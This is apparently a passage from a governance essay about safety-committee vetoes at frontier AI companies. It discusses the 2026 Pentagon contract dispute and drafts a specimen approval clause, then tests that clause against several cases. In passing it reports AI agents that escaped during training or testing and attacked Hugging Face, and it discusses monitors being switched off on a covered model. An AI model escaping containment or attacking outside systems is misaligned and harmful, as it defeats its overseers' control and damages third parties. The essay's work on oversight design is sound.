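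Managers could stay below a compute threshold by splitting a run into parts or using a more efficient method. They could also keep training an old model, which would never count as starting a new one. A drafter can deal with some of this by counting related runs together and treating a restart after a pause as a new start. Efficiency is a harder problem because a run of a size that needs no approval this year may produce a dangerous model next year, so the veto holder needs the right to lower the threshold.

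### The Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, whose models already ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei announced the refusal on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

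OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but argued that the contract, existing law and its technical controls ruled out much the same uses. Its models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Critics objected that a limit based on current law disappears if the law changes. Within days OpenAI negotiated an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the company had rushed the announcement.

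Both chief executives spoke for their companies, and there is no public evidence that a safety body made the decision at either one. Anthropic's trust had no vote on the contract, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether its safety committee reviewed OpenAI's deal.

Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* treats the episode as a test of corporate structure. He argues that OpenAI did not visibly resist despite having the most elaborate mission controls in the industry, while Anthropic resisted with weaker ones. He attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form", and says OpenAI's structure "fires on the wrong triggers".

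Goldblatt's point about triggers seems right, since a contract can change how a military uses a model without any new release. The comparison between the companies is weaker evidence, because it rests on one confrontation and OpenAI did obtain some limits. He also argues that no private company can withstand a government determined to compel it. A committee could have rejected OpenAI's contract but not protected the company from the kind of treatment Anthropic received.

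Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. These early rulings concerned how far the government may punish a supplier. Neither they nor the changes to OpenAI's contract addressed who inside an AI company should approve military terms.

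Signing a contract is a clear moment for a veto, but the veto holder may not be able to learn what the customer intends. If a group holds the veto, at least one member would need a security clearance, and might not be allowed to explain a concern to the others. A wrong refusal could cost the company far more than the contract. The work might also go to a less scrupulous supplier, although companies can use that argument to justify almost anything.

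A safety committee has a good claim to approve or reject contract terms that remove safeguards or monitoring, because it already has the expertise to judge them. It has a weaker claim to decide which customers the company should help. Many people would want someone to ask whether an AI company should work for a particular army, but a committee of computer scientists and bankers has no special authority to decide that.

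### A specimen clause

The clause below combines a short list, a measurable trigger and a residual power over decisions the list leaves out. The numbers are illustrative.

> The company needs the committee's written approval before it does any of the following, directly or through a company it controls: (a) gives anyone outside the company access to a covered model for the first time; (b) lets its staff or AI agents use a covered model, except to train or test it; (c) gives another organisation the means to copy a covered model's weights, or to run the model outside the company's monitoring, whether by sale, licence, merger or otherwise; (d) starts or resumes a training run that it expects to use more than 10^27 operations; or (e) weakens its written security standard for weights, or changes this clause. A model is covered if it scores 50% or more on any of the committee's tests of cyberattack,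 biological weapons or autonomous AI research, or if the company cannot show that it would score less. A later version needs new approval if it scores at least five points more than the version the committee last approved. The committee may suspend any other decision about a covered model for up to 30 days if it reasonably believes that the decision could contribute to mass casualties or to loss of control over the model. The committee must answer a request within 21 days of receiving the test results and any contract terms, not counting time spent waiting for information, and must give written reasons for a refusal or suspension. If it misses the deadline, the company may proceed, unless the company caused the delay. The company must report any loss of control over a model to the committee within two days. The committee may enforce this clause in court in its own name and at the company's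 expense.

The training threshold in paragraph 1(d) is ten times the amount of computation SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. The deadline and the duty to give reasons follow the Belgian rules. The draft mentions controlled companies because of the Delaware cases in which a veto did not apply to a subsidiary. Paragraph 5 gives the committee the right to sue that the Ben & Jerry's directors lacked.

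### Five tests of the clause

If the committee has approved a model that scores 51%, the company can release a minor update, such as a faster version that scores 53%, without new approval. It can then release a version that scores 55%, but one that scores 57% needs approval, because the clause compares each version with the one the committee last approved. Under a rule like this, Murati would not have had to inquire about GPT-4 Turbo. But the rule doesn't cover an update that gives the model access to more systems without raising its score, such as connecting it to customers' email and bank accounts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "significant new features", which would include this case, but people would disagree about whether it includes many others.

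Suppose the company has a stronger model that scores 70% and wants all its engineers to write code with it. Paragraph 1(b) requires approval, even if the company never plans to sell the model. The weak point is the exception for training and testing, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during that kind of work. OpenAI's decision to resume cyber tests after a server crash would not have needed approval as the start of a large training run either. The committee could have suspended the tests under paragraph 3, but only if it had heard about the crash.

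The clause works best for transfers of weights to a cloud partner. Paragraph 1(c) covers these transfers whether the parties call the deal a sale or a support contract, and even if the transfer goes through a subsidiary. It does not cover rented servers that the developer controls and monitors. The clause fails if the model scored 47% when the partner received it and scores 56% a year later with better tools. The committee can then stop further transfers, but it can't stop the partner from using the copy it already has unless the original licence gave the company a right to suspend that use.

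The clause mostly doesn't cover moving compute from safety to products. Suppose managers move 5,000 of the 8,000 chips used for safety work to a new video product. If those chips were monitoring a covered model, the committee could argue that switching off the monitors might lead to loss of control. If they were running long-term research, the committee would struggle to show that this particular decision could contribute to a disaster. The gap is partly deliberate, since closing it would let the committee reopen every budget. Guaranteeing safety work a minimum share of compute would be better than extending the veto, though the company and the committee would then argue about which work counts.

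The worst gap in the list involves defence contracts. Suppose a defence ministry wants a publicly available model with some of its refusals removed. If the model will run on the ministry's own network without the company's monitoring, paragraph 1(c) applies and the committee can set conditions. If it stays on monitored servers, nothing on the list applies. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily raise the model's score on capability tests, because good tests already use a version that rarely refuses.

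The residual power would help little with the ministry. Almost any weapons contract "could contribute to mass casualties", so the company would argue that the drafters cannot have meant to include lawful military use. Any suspension would also end after 30 days. The list should probably also include "supplies a covered model with weaker safeguards than the committee approved", which would fix part of this. The clause still would not cover a police force that used an ordinary model, with every safeguard in place, to read millions of people's messages. It would therefore leave out one of the two limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, because that limit protects civil liberties more than physical safety.

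### The case for a broader or a narrower clause

The best argument for a broader clause is that the specimen has gaps in all five cases, even though its drafter could learn from the events of 2026. The companies' own frameworks could fill the gaps, but managers control them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate still decides, unless the board reverses the decision. OpenAI presents material changes to its newer framework to the safety committee "for oversight", which sounds weaker than approval.

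A broad power also does little harm if the committee holding it is sensible, because the committee can approve whole classes of harmless decisions in advance. If its power is too narrow, it can't expand that power itself. OpenAI's safety committee has been restrained so far, at least in public. Supporters of this approach could replace paragraph 3 with a requirement that the committee approve "any decision that materially affects the safety of a covered model", and keep the deadline and the duty to give reasons.

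Supporters of a narrower clause can argue that people obey a clear one faster. U.S. Steel reversed itself at Granite City within weeks, while the directors of Ben & Jerry's spent years in court over what their mission covered. A part-time committee that receives 40 requests a month will also read each one less carefully, and may approve one it should have blocked. The more decisions the committee controls, the more reason investors, partners and governments have to influence who sits on it.

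A narrow clause might keep only paragraphs 1(a) to 1(c), the deadline and the right to sue. It would not have prevented the July 2026 attack, and its supporters would have to rely on regulators and courts to deal with dangerous training and testing. They could fairly reply that the broader power OpenAI's committee arguably held did not prevent the attack either.

The best scope for the veto depends largely on how many people work for its holder. A committee with 30 evaluators and its own compute could probably use the residual power well, because it could find out what was happening in the research clusters without waiting for a report. A few part-time directors with no staff would do better with a veto over three decisions they can study properly.
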